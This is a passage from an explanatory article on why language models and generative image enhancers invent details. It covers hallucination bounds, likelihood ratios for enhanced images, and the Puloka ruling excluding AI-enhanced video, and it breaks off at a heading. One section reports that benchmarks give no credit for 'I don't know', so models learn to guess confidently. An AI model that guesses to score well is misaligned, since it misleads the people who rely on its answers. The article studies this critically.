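$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here V is the set of valid statements, and δ is the difference between how often the model generates the statements it accepts and how often those statements appear in real text.

The proof adds up two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting errors. The model gives each error it accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, it writes those errors at least a tenth of the time. The second is rejecting valid statements. If the valid statements it rejects make up 30% of real text, the model must write rejected statements 30% of the time, give or take δ. But it gives each rejected statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must be errors. The factor of two appears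 because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

δ should be small after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text and is scored on how much probability it gives to that text. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down together would improve the score, so good training should already have made that adjustment.

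Each person has only 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the third term of the 2024 bound is 300/364, or 0.82. That far exceeds a single-occurrence share of 20%, so the bound gives no minimum error rate. In their extension to arbitrary facts with one right answer per question, Kalai and colleagues replace the corrections with much smaller ones. With 100 million training examples and the same 20% share, a calibrated model must give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

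Companies train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because of how the field grades models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. On the plate with one doubtful character, answering "8" scores 0.6 points on average, while admitting doubt scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.75 the deduction is 3, so answering "8" scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, and admitting doubt is better.

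The arithmetic is sound and shows that such tests give chatbots an incentive to guess, but it does not measure how much of their guessing comes from the tests and how much from other parts of their training.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on data in which they controlled how often records repeated. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records appearing only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

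A rate of 50% where every fact appears once need not break the bound, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration and these models became less calibrated as the share of such facts rose. Miao and Kearns use the inequality as a guide and do not check it strictly, so their result supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Kalai and Vempala were the paper's two reviewers.

The theorem allows a model to hallucinate less if it is less calibrated, and Miao and Kearns tested this too. They trained four small language models on invented biographies and made some of them overconfident by repeating a few of the examples. In one run, 28% of the facts occurred once, and a small model called T5 received 5% of its examples ten times near the end of training. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, and its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. With two versions of GPT-2, whose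 design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns think the method works by steering a model towards facts it has already learned well. They warn that the model may then produce those facts too often.

Miscalibration does not help a model avoid falsehoods if it keeps making new claims. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training text. They assume, like Kalai and Vempala, that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If a model innovates at all, calibrated or not, it almost certainly has some chance of stating a falsehood. This is because, if at most K statements are true and |U| are unseen, any given unseen statement the model might write has a probability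 of at most K/|U| of being true. A similar argument gives the rate of falsehoods. If K/|U| is one in a million, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false.

That very strong conclusion comes from the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala give a counterexample. Anyone who reads that Alex Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday can conclude that he has eaten there at some point. The second statement may be new, but it is certainly true. The theorem covers new claims that nothing in the training text supports, not sound inferences from that text.

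### Facts the model has seen

A model can also get a fact wrong after reading it many times, if it lacks the space to store it. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, isolate this problem by assuming that the model sees every true fact in training and that all other claims are false. The model then only has to recognise what it has seen, which it does by giving each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. A *Bloom filter* does a version of this task in software. It uses little memory to check whether an item is on a list, and it never misses a listed item but sometimes accepts one that isn't there.

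Guo and Li found the least memory this task needs when the facts are random and very rare among the possible claims. In bits per fact, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of true claims and those of false ones, a measure of how easily the two sets of scores can be told apart. They then worked out the best use of limited memory when training penalises confident mistakes by the usual logarithmic rule. Every true claim gets the same high score. Most false claims get zero, but a fraction q of them get exactly the same high score as the true ones, where

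$$\text{bits per fact} = \log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

With 10 bits per fact, q is 1 in 1,024, so if there are a million false claims for every true one, about 977 false claims share the top score with each true claim. No cut-off can separate them from the true claim, because the scores are identical. More generally, Guo and Li show that once the memory is fully used, a stricter cut-off reduces false claims only by rejecting more true ones.

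This result depends on how errors are counted. Guo and Li average over true claims and false claims separately, so wrongly accepting one false claim in a thousand adds little to the measured error, however many false claims there are. If every claim counted equally, those 977 false claims would outweigh the one true claim, and a model with too little memory would have a lower error if it forgot most of the facts. The example of the roof inspector's compressed photograph weighted errors equally, and its most accurate system missed far more cracks than it invented.

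Guo and Li trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The networks gave most other strings scores near zero, but scored some as high as those they were meant to recognise. The scores were more spread out than the theory predicts, though the networks used only about 12% more information than the minimum for the errors they made. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to models that also learn general rules. When the total information is limited, whatever a model uses for rules is unavailable for isolated facts, so a model that reasons well may still be poor at recalling facts such as birthdays.

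Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine unseen facts and badly stored ones in a single bound. There are N questions, each with K equally likely answers. The model sees the answers to M of them, stores what it can in B bits, and must then answer every question. If c = M/N is the share of answers it has seen, its average error rate is at least

$$c\,\delta^{*}(B/M) + (1-c)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

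where δ*(r) is the lowest possible error rate when a model stores r bits per answer. The second part is pure guessing on questions it never saw. With 5,000 questions, ten possible answers to each and 160 bits of memory, Wang and colleagues calculate the following minimum error rates:

| Answers seen | Bits per answer | Error on seen questions | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
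| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

Storing one answer exactly takes 3.32 bits, so the memory has room for about 48. Showing the model more answers slightly lowers its overall error but makes it much less reliable on the questions it has seen. These are averages, so a model could still store 48 answers exactly and guess the rest. Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models by teaching several of them random pairs of names and digits, using a small set of extra parameters. Errors on the taught pairs rose towards the chance level of 90% as the number of pairs grew, and a larger set of extra parameters delayed the rise.

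Unlike the single-occurrence theorem, memory limits could explain invented references. A model may store a title too coarsely to reproduce it, even if the title appears in fifty reference lists. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because only one of these experiments used real references, and Guo and Li limited that one to book identification numbers.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

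The title of the 2024 paper suggests that language models must invent facts, but Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject that reading. Kalai and colleagues limit the claim to *base models*, which have had only pretraining, and give a simple counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer whatever these cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would imitate ordinary text so poorly that it would be badly miscalibrated, and the theorem therefore wouldn't apply to it. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the match was worse after further training. But the charts measure a simpler kind of calibration than the one in the theorem.

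Another argument for inevitability comes from the theory of computation. No general method can answer some kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a given program will ever stop, so a computer that must answer every such question will sometimes be wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks what changes if the system may decline to answer. It can then avoid every error by always declining, so the limit applies to how much it can answer. For a mathematical theory rich enough to include ordinary arithmetic, no program can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may decline all the others. Imamura notes that this result does not show how often real systems go wrong, and it has little bearing on facts such as people's birthdays.

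Neither argument therefore applies to *abstention*, an output that says the record does not settle the matter, though a model that abstains answers fewer questions. Guo and Li's result implies that abstaining correctly is harder for a model that relies on its own memory. The program with the database can look up whether it has an answer. A model with limited memory has no exact list of what it was trained on, so it has no exact rule for when to abstain. As the number of possible falsehoods grows without limit, the model must either accept some of them or reject every true claim. This limit does not apply if the model can consult documents outside its parameters.

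### Writing from memory and writing from a source

All these bounds concern text written from memory. When a model summarises a document, translates a letter or writes up an interview from a transcript, the source text is available while it writes. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why it must invent anything in that case, because a checker could compare each statement with the source and discard those that lack support. They note that OpenAI reported a larger reduction in errors made when working from a source text than in errors made from memory.

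Models still add unsupported statements to summaries, at rates that depend on the model and the task, and some of the causes are known. Wang and colleagues put long lists of facts into the prompt and asked about one near the middle in different words. Errors rose as the lists grew, even though the prompt contained every answer. Kalai and colleagues add that when a model's search tool finds nothing, grading still rewards guessing if it gives no credit for saying so. These are failures of particular systems, and better systems could reduce them without contradicting any of the theorems.

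Checking a summary against its source text resembles the consistency check for images, but it can achieve more. An enlarged photograph needs more detail than the record contains, so a consistent picture may still be wrong about the plate. A summary needs less detail than its source text, so it can be written without inventing anything. However, the check can't catch errors in the text itself. If a transcription program guessed at a name in patchy audio, the summary can repeat that name faithfully and still be wrong about the conversation.

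A clear photograph of a license plate has no natural way to show that a character is unknown. A written report can say that the plate ends in an 8 or a B, and that 8 is somewhat more likely. That sentence is accurate and agrees with the record. It also looks realistic, because witnesses and police officers regularly write such sentences. A language model therefore doesn't face the conflict that forces an image model to choose a character.

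A language model's freedom to leave a fact unknown depends on the kind of text it imitates. Obituaries give dates of birth and rarely say that the date is unknown, so a model that imitates obituaries will supply a date even when it lacks the right one. Even training text full of "I don't know" doesn't teach a model when to say it if the model merely copies how often people do, because people wrote those words when they lacked the answer themselves, and the model lacks different answers. If a police report form has seven boxes for the plate number and no way to enter a question mark, a model that has to fill in every box must invent any characters it lacks, just as an image model must when it has to draw the plate.

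## What makes an output evidence: the argument step by step

A photograph is evidence about a scene because it would probably have looked different if the scene had been different. Forensic scientists put a number on this with the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation if one claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. For the plate with one doubtful character,

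$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{the car has an 8})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{the car has a B})}$$

If the ratio is 1, the observation is equally probable under both explanations and does not help anyone choose between them. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) calls this the logically correct framework for interpreting evidence. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, prefers a calculated ratio wherever there is enough data.

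Multiplying the odds from all the other evidence by the ratio gives the odds that a claim is true, which can then be converted to a probability. If 8s and Bs are equally common, a ratio of 1.5 turns even odds into 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%. If there are nine Bs for every 8, the same smear turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 6, or about 14%. Lawyers call mistaking the ratio for this probability the *prosecutor's fallacy*, and the Forensic Science Regulator suggests a standard warning against it for experts' reports.

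### What a crisp 8 is worth

A smear that leans to 8 is produced by 60% of cars with an 8 and 40% of cars with a B, so its ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The best guess is an 8 for exactly those smears, so it has the same ratio. Posterior sampling adds a second chance of error. It prints an 8 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 for a car with an 8, and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 for a car with a B. The ratio falls to 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08.

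The last column of the table gives the mutual information between the observation and the true character. One full bit would settle the matter.

| Observation | Probability if 8 | Probability if B | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smear that leans to 8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.029 |
| Crisp 8 from the best guess | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.029 |
| Crisp 8 from posterior sampling | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 0.001 |
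| Crisp 8 in a clear photograph, misread once in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 999 | 0.989 |

The three crisp 8s can look identical. Mistaking the best guess for a clear photograph overstates its strength as evidence by a factor of 666, and mistaking a posterior sample for one overstates it by a factor of over 900. A viewer cannot tell the right ratio from the picture alone, because the ratio depends on how the picture was produced.

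On the Regulator's verbal scale, an expert would report ratios from about 1 to 3, which include both 1.5 and 1.08, as not helping to decide between the claims. A ratio of 999 is at the top of the band for observations that are "much more probable" under one claim than the other.

### Processing cannot add information about the case

A theorem called the *data processing inequality* sets the limit here. If a system makes its output from the record alone, then

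$$I(X;\hat X) \le I(X;Y)$$

so the output carries no more information about the source than the record does. As EPFL, the Swiss technical university, explains in its statement of the theorem, this holds for any processing, with or without randomness. The proof is short. Once the record is known, the output tells us nothing further about the source, so record and output together carry exactly I(X;Y). The output by itself cannot carry more than the two together.

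The same reasoning applies to likelihood ratios. Someone who already has the smear should not change the ratio after seeing the enhanced picture, because the chance of getting that picture from that smear is the same whether the car's plate had an 8 or a B.

For someone who has only the output, the ratio is a weighted average of the ratios of all the records that could have led to that output, so it can be higher than the ratio of the actual record. Suppose that half of a camera's pictures are smears like ours and the other half are clear enough to read with 99% accuracy. A program that prints its best guess for both kinds prints an 8 for 79.5% of the cars with an 8 and 20.5% of those with a B. The ratio is 3.9, which is far too low for the clear pictures (99) and too high for the smears (1.5). The inequality still holds, because it limits the information averaged over all cases. But a supplier's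 overall accuracy figure would overstate how well the program does on the worst records, which are the ones people most want to enhance.

A model trained on millions of photographs does add information, but as Wits University's *Does the inequality kill super-resolution?* explains, that information is about images in general. Take the grey block that fits an 8 and a B equally well, in the district where 60% of plates have an 8. A trained system could learn that 60% and print 8s accordingly. It would print them just as often for cars with a B, so the likelihood ratio of a printed 8 would be exactly 1. The 60% is real knowledge, but it belongs in the investigator's starting odds. Anyone who includes it there and then treats the printed 8 as further support counts it twice.

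Treating repeated runs as independent evidence is a similar mistake. If ten posterior samples from one smear all show an 8, multiplying their ratios gives 1.08 to the tenth power, about 2.2. The correct figure is 1.48, and no number of runs can raise it above 1.5. The Regulator warns experts about this kind of double counting. Six separate frames with independent blur, all favoring 8, would be much stronger evidence, with a combined ratio of about 11.

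The legitimate way to get around the inequality is to add new records. Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing CCTV*, found that pixelation made people worse at matching faces, and that averaging several pixelated images of the same person undid the loss. Each image had kept different information about the face. But the extra images must show the person in the recording. If an operator guides the enhancement with photographs of a suspect, the result may resemble the suspect whoever was in front of the camera, so the resemblance is almost no evidence that the suspect was the person recorded.

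### The argument against realistic outputs as evidence

The case against using such outputs as evidence can be set out in five steps:

1. The record does not settle some question about the source.
2. The output is realistic, so it shows a definite answer to that question.
3. The system had only the record and its general training, so the answer is a guess.
4. Viewers cannot tell guessed detail from recorded detail.
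5. The output therefore misleads people if someone shows it to them as a record.

Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* makes the broader claim that models become more uncertain about the scene as their pictures become more realistic, and that this uncertainty appears as false details. This overstates the entropy theorem of Cohen and colleagues, and the five steps do not depend on the broader claim.

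### Is the question really open?

A photograph of a licence plate may contain enough information to identify characters that people cannot read. In *Forensic Reconstruction of Severely Degraded License Plates*, Lorch, Agarwal and Farid (2019) trained a network on 10 million artificial plates and then on a million degraded copies of real ones. They tested it on 1,000 photographs of real plates. When the pictures were 25 pixels wide and moderately noisy, the network read 72.9% of characters correctly, against 33.3% for people in an earlier study of a similar task. When the researchers covered a character with a grey patch, the network failed to read it, so it was not just inferring characters from their neighbours.

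So illegibility is poor evidence for the first step. A good reading rate doesn't settle every question either. If the network's mistakes were spread evenly over the 36 other possible answers, a reading of "8" would be about 97 times as probable from a real 8 as from a real B. But Lorch and colleagues found that the network mostly confused characters that look alike, so the ratio for 8 against B is probably much lower than for 8 against, say, L. An investigator needs the error rate for the pair in dispute, measured on pictures as bad as the one in the case.

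Software can try to flag readings that may be wrong. In *Benchmarking Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for License Plate Recognition*, Schirrmacher, Lorch and colleagues (2023) obtained several readings of each plate and treated disagreement between them as a warning. They scored how well the warnings identified wrong characters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is guessing. The method they recommend for police work scored around 0.96 with one kind of mild noise, but between 0.59 and 0.72 on badly degraded plates. As they point out, an investigator who cannot read the plate has no other way to check the answer, and the warnings are least reliable on such plates.

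### How good are the guesses?

A guessed detail can still be useful. The best guess at the plate is right 60% of the time, and other guesses may be much better or worse. Internet users had "unmasked" a US federal agent with the chatbot Grok and identified the wrong man. Cooper and Farid (2026) then tested such guesses about faces in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification*. They removed the lower half of the face from 400 portraits and asked commercial AI tools to restore it, using Grok on only 80 of them. A face-recognition program then scored each result's similarity to the original on a scale from −1 to 1.

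| Faces compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
| Original and version restored by Gemini | 0.52 |
| Original and version restored by Grok | 0.51 |
| Original and version restored by ChatGPT | 0.34 |
| Celebrities and their lookalikes | 0.15 |
| Different people of the same race and gender | 0.04 |

The restored faces resemble the right person more than a lookalike does, so they carry some information about identity. Much of it may come from the eyes and forehead, which the tools were given. The study does not compare the half-faces with the originals, so it can't show whether restoration improved the match. The comparison also favored the tools, because each half-face came from the same photograph used to check the result. When the researchers removed real Covid masks from photographs of US senators and compared the results with official portraits,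 the averages were 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini.

Cooper and Farid also had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, and the similarity ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Someone who ran it only once would not know whether they had one of the better or worse faces.

### Can viewers tell, and how much do they trust what they see?

In most experiments on this, people judge whether a whole image is real or generated. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which people did no better than chance at distinguishing generated portraits from photographs, and training helped very little. In another study it describes, the people who made the most errors were also the most confident. Results for other images vary. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people were right about 69% of the time for everyday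 scenes and 60% for more specialised ones. They took most of the generated images in the specialised group for real, recognising only 40%.

In the user study in *Multiple Exemplars-based Hallucination for Face Super-resolution and Editing* (2020), 51 people tried to tell enlarged faces from real high-resolution ones. Participants with a background in computing were wrong 35% of the time, and the others 44%. About 60% of participants thought a sharper version of the enlarged faces looked more realistic than a smoother one, although the sharper version scored lower for accuracy.

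Even this is not quite what the argument needs, because a juror may know that a program has enhanced a picture and still be unable to say which details it added. In the closest test, by Kim and colleagues, two experts could not pick out the brain scans with planted errors. The team's detection software did better, so the claim that viewers cannot tell may not hold for a trained examiner with the right tools.

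There is little direct evidence for the other half of the claim, that people give such pictures too much weight. Above the Law, a legal news site, says there has been very little study of how enhancing a video affects reasoning in court. Sandra Ristovska, who directs a research centre on visual evidence, says in CU Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025) that people will trust a match from a poor image once it has gone through AI, but this is her informed opinion rather than an experimental finding.

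The Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?* reports a fairly similar experiment, which found that slowing a recording could make an act look more deliberate than it was. Showing viewers the normal-speed version as well reduced this bias but did not remove it. The comparison is imperfect because slow motion stretches what the camera recorded and need not invent any objects. Still, the experiment suggests that putting the original smear beside the enhanced plate would help but might not be enough.

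The argument fails if viewers know how weak the crisp 8 is as evidence. An expert who presents the picture as one of two possible readings, with a ratio of 1.5, misleads nobody. The conclusion is about presenting an output as a record, and it would apply equally to a drawing presented that way.

### Making faint information visible

The best reply to the argument is that enhancement can help people use information already in the record. The data processing inequality assumes an ideal observer, who extracts everything the record contains. In its abstract, *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* states that no processing can help such an observer classify a picture, and examines when processing helps the imperfect classifiers used in practice. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction. When the cause of the damage is unknown, they recommend keeping the classifier fixed and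 restoring the picture in whatever way reduces that classifier's errors.

*Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) measures how much information a given class of observers can get out of an image. Suppose a person cannot see which way the smear leans, but a program can. The smear gives that person 0 usable bits, and the program's best guess gives them 0.029. The program has increased what the person can use without adding to what the record contains, and it can never give them more than 0.029 bits. So this reply is correct, but it supports a stronger claim only when the record is strong and the main limit is what the human eye can detect, as with many of the plates that Lorch and colleagues tested.

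AI enlargement does not clearly help people recognise faces. In *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*, Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022) shrank photographs of 30 celebrities to 20 or 32 pixels across, then enlarged each one with an AI program and with plain bicubic interpolation. Each of 135 volunteers saw half of the faces in one version and half in the other. The researchers discarded nine volunteers whose answers were mostly blank or not serious. The AI versions looked much better, but people recognised them about one percentage point less often on average.

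Results for individual faces differed widely from the average. With AI, recognition of Bruce Willis rose by 32 points, while recognition of Hillary Clinton, whom the program had made look younger, fell by 25. Velan and colleagues suggest that such programs make faces more ordinary and remove the distinctive features people use to recognize each other. This is less of a problem for number plates, because their characters are standard.

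Three of the four researchers worked for Amped Software, which sells forensic tools. A more serious limit is that the scoring counted both blank answers and wrong names as failures. If the sharper pictures had led people to name the wrong celebrity when the blurred ones made them give up, the results would not show it, and that would be the more important difference in a criminal investigation. The volunteers also knew these faces well, whereas witnesses and jurors often don't know the face they are shown.

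Studies of automatic face recognition don't support enhancement in general either. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, found that applying restoration tools indiscriminately made recognition substantially worse, while applying them selectively improved it. Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, in *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*, tried one of the same tools, CodeFormer, and did not get the improvement they expected.

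### Leads need less than proof

An investigator can act on evidence too weak for a trial. Suppose everything else known about a crime leaves two equally likely cars, one with an 8 in the doubtful place on its plate and one with a B. An officer who follows the best guess visits the right car first 60% of the time, and one who follows a posterior sample does so 52% of the time. Even a small improvement on a coin toss helps if a wrong visit wastes only an hour, but neither figure is high enough to justify an armed arrest.

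The Regulator separates the two uses. An *investigative* opinion lists possible explanations for a finding without indicating how strongly the finding supports any of them. An *evaluative* opinion compares two rival claims and gives a likelihood ratio. Amped Software's *DeepPlate* (2024) makes a similar distinction for the company's own plate reader. It recommends using the reader alongside human analysis to narrow down leads, but considers AI enhancement of plates and faces unreliable as legal evidence for now.

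For leads, a list of possible characters is usually more useful than a single sharp image, which shows only one possibility for each character. In the test of 25-pixel plates, the correct character was the network's first choice 72.9% of the time and among its first five choices 93.3% of the time.

Enhancing an image can also make a face search worse. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), a reference document on the US standards agency's website, includes a security-camera image that returned the right man with a low score when searched. After enhancement, the search did not return him at all. The document advises extreme caution with generative tools and says examiners must compare any candidate with the original image.

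That last rule also prevents a circular argument. If the police find a car because its plate has an 8, the 8 doesn't confirm that the printout was right, since every car they found that way would have one.

### Older methods and human witnesses

Defenders of enhancement can point out that nobody reads a photograph without assumptions. Forensic Focus' *Unscrambling Pixels* presents classical restoration as the reversal of a known defect. To remove motion blur, for example, an analyst estimates how the camera moved and uses that estimate to reverse the blur. If an adjustment is fully reversible, like brightening a picture without clipping any pixel values, the likelihood ratio stays the same.

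Yet the analyst may be wrong about how the camera moved. Such mistakes differ from a generative model's mainly in how they look. A wrong estimate of the blur often leaves ripples or doubled edges that alert the viewer, while a generative model's mistake can be a clean B in the correct font. The difference is only one of degree, because some older methods also create false structures that look real.

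Witnesses fill gaps too. A witness who says "it was an 8" and is right 60% of the time is worth no more than the best guess, and is just as misleading if the jury fully believes them. But a lawyer can ask how far away the witness stood and how sure they are, and jurors know from experience that people misremember things. Somebody can question a picture in the same way only if they know how the program works and how often it fails on records this poor. The Regulator's guidance already asks this of experts, who must use validated methods and give enough detail for other experts to examine their reasoning.

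### Questions that do not depend on the guess

A likelihood ratio compares two claims, so the same output can be weak evidence on one question and strong evidence on another. Suppose a K would leave a smear that leans to 8 only once in a thousand times. The crisp 8 from the best guess then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.001, or 600, for 8 against K, but still only 1.5 for 8 against B. If a suspect's car has a K in that place, the picture is good evidence in the suspect's favour. It would be wrong to exclude the picture because the program had guessed between 8 and B.

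The picture may also answer questions unrelated to the plate, such as whether the vehicle was a van or had its lights on, but it is hard to know which parts are reliable. If a program has removed a face mask from a portrait, anyone who recognises the chin is relying on a chin the program generated. The eyes may come from the camera, but the viewer needs the original photograph to check that the program didn't change them.

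## Enhanced images and AI-written statements in policing and the courts

Courts seldom calculate a likelihood ratio for a picture. A judge decides whether the jury may see it, and the jury decides how much to believe it. The best-known ruling on an AI-enhanced recording came from a trial court in King County, Washington, in March 2024, in a case where the defence wanted to use the enhanced version.

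### Washington v. Puloka

In 2021 Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people at a sports bar, and a bystander recorded about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. Puloka said he had acted in self-defence. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, his lawyers argued that the video would show him trying to calm the confrontation before he had to shoot.

The original film was already in evidence, but it was blurry and low in resolution, with blocky edges. The defence hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker, to improve it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* describes how he enlarged and sharpened the film with an AI program from Topaz Labs, then processed the result in an Adobe program. He told the court that he had no forensic training. He did not know what videos Topaz had used to train its models, or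 whether the models were generative, and he agreed that the algorithms were "opaque and proprietary". Topaz Labs strongly recommends against using its AI for forensic or legal work.

The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. He said that the enhanced frames had about sixteen times as many pixels as the originals, that objects had changed shape and colour, and that the program had removed some of what the camera recorded and added things it did not record. He also objected that nobody could analyse the frame structure of the enhanced film. Cameras usually save some video frames whole and store others as differences from neighbouring frames, so part of what appears in one frame may come from an earlier or later moment. An examiner can identify those parts in the original file,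 but not after a program has redrawn every frame.

SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that forensic experts thought the enhanced film gave an "illusion of clarity", and that Puloka's lawyers called the criticism "exaggerated and overblown".

Washington applies the *Frye* test, named after a 1923 federal decision. Under this test, a court admits evidence from a new scientific method only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. The choice of community matters a great deal here, because film editors use programs like this one all the time. The judge chose forensic video analysts, and found that they had not reviewed the program, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence had offered no appeal ruling, article or validation test that supported the program.

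The judge also gave two reasons that did not depend on the *Frye* test. Expert evidence in Washington must be reliable and helpful to the jury, and the enhanced film was not. A judge may also exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. The judge said that the film "does not show with integrity what actually happened", and that admitting it could lead to a long side trial about how the software worked.

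Both sides used the original film instead, as KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports, and another defence expert could still base his testimony on it. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he was sentenced to life without parole. As of late 2025, Criminal Legal News, which writes for the defence side, had found no published US decision approving generative enhancement of video as trial evidence. This gives the ruling only limited support, because a trial court's decision does not bind other courts and it is unclear how many parties have tried. *Court excludes AI-enhanced videos from trial evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the exclusion but expect that courts may eventually accept similar tools.

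### How good were the reasons?

Any method that enlarges a frame fourfold in each direction produces sixteen times as many pixels, so that figure alone is little evidence against an enhanced image. Bicubic interpolation, which forensic analysts have used for decades, also has to calculate about fifteen of every sixteen pixels. The important difference is where the new values come from. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body that sets standards for this work, considers *nearest neighbour* the most accurate method for small objects. In a fourfold enlargement, it copies each original pixel into a block of sixteen, and nobody would mistake the resulting mosaic for a detailed photograph. A generative program fills the same space with whatever usually appears in such places.

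Reproducibility is a better reason, but it has limits too. SWGDE warns that the processes used in machine-learning enlargement can be hard to identify and repeat. An expert could remove much of that difficulty by recording the exact version, settings and random numbers, so that a second examiner would get the same guesses as the first. But a network can fill in nearly the same face on every run and still get the face wrong.

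The objection most likely to matter in later cases is that nobody had tested the program on comparable recordings. If the dispute had been about whether a man's hand was empty, the defence could have staged scenes with and without an object in the hand, and filmed them on the same kind of phone, at the same distance and in the same light. It could then have enhanced the films and counted the mistakes. To be 95% confident that each error rate was below 1%, it would have needed about 300 clips of empty hands without a mistake, and another 300 of hands holding an object. That is a lot of work for one trial, but it would provide the two probabilities needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

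Under *Frye*, the judge considers whether specialists accept the method. Acceptance usually follows from such a test, but *Frye* does not require one. Federal courts and many states instead follow *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision under which the judge considers testing and error rates as well as acceptance. The Topaz film would probably have failed under *Daubert* too, since the defence had no error rate to offer.

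Puloka's side has some merit, because a defendant only has to raise a reasonable doubt, not prove what happened. Even one plausible version of events that fits the blurred frames could therefore matter to a jury. But that is a reason to tell the jury everything the frames might show. A single sharp film shows only one possibility and leaves out the others, including those that favour the prosecution.

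### Copies, illustrations and discarded attempts

A lawyer may try to avoid the question of reliability by calling an enhanced film a copy or a visual aid. US federal rules generally admit a duplicate as readily as the original, but the duplicate must be accurate. Criminal Legal News therefore advises defence lawyers to argue that a generative enhancement is a reconstruction, and that whoever offers it must show that the method works. A visual aid must also fairly represent what it illustrates. This reasoning seems right, and it applies equally when the defence offers the film, as in Puloka.

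The same guide tells lawyers to demand the software version, the settings and the activity logs, and to ask whether the operator made several attempts and why they chose this one. The last question matters because an operator who wants a particular result can nearly always get it. Suppose an operator runs a posterior sampler five times on the smeared number plate and keeps a picture with an 8 if one turns up. Even if the smear leans to B, so that each run has only a 40% chance of showing an 8, at least one of the five will show an 8 with probability $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. The likelihood ratio of the chosen picture is about 1.01, so it is almost worthless as evidence of an 8, but only someone who knows about the discarded runs can work that out.

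Enhancement can leave visible errors. Criminal Legal News lists waxy skin, tattoos or logos that change shape between frames, glasses that blend into the face, and clean white teeth where the original showed a blurred, closed mouth. Footage without these errors may still contain invented detail, and better programs leave fewer of them. If somebody has deleted the original, the defence can't try another method or check the enhanced version against it, and the guide suggests asking the court to exclude the footage or penalise the loss. The same problem would arise if a phone or codec filled in detail before saving the file, because there would be no unaltered original.

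None of these safeguards operates before trial. The internet users who "unmasked" a federal agent with Grok and picked out the wrong man did not need a judge's permission, and neither do police who publish an enhanced picture of a suspect. By the time a court could consider the picture, people may already have named someone, and a witness who has seen it may remember that face instead of the one they originally saw.

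### A victim who speaks after his death

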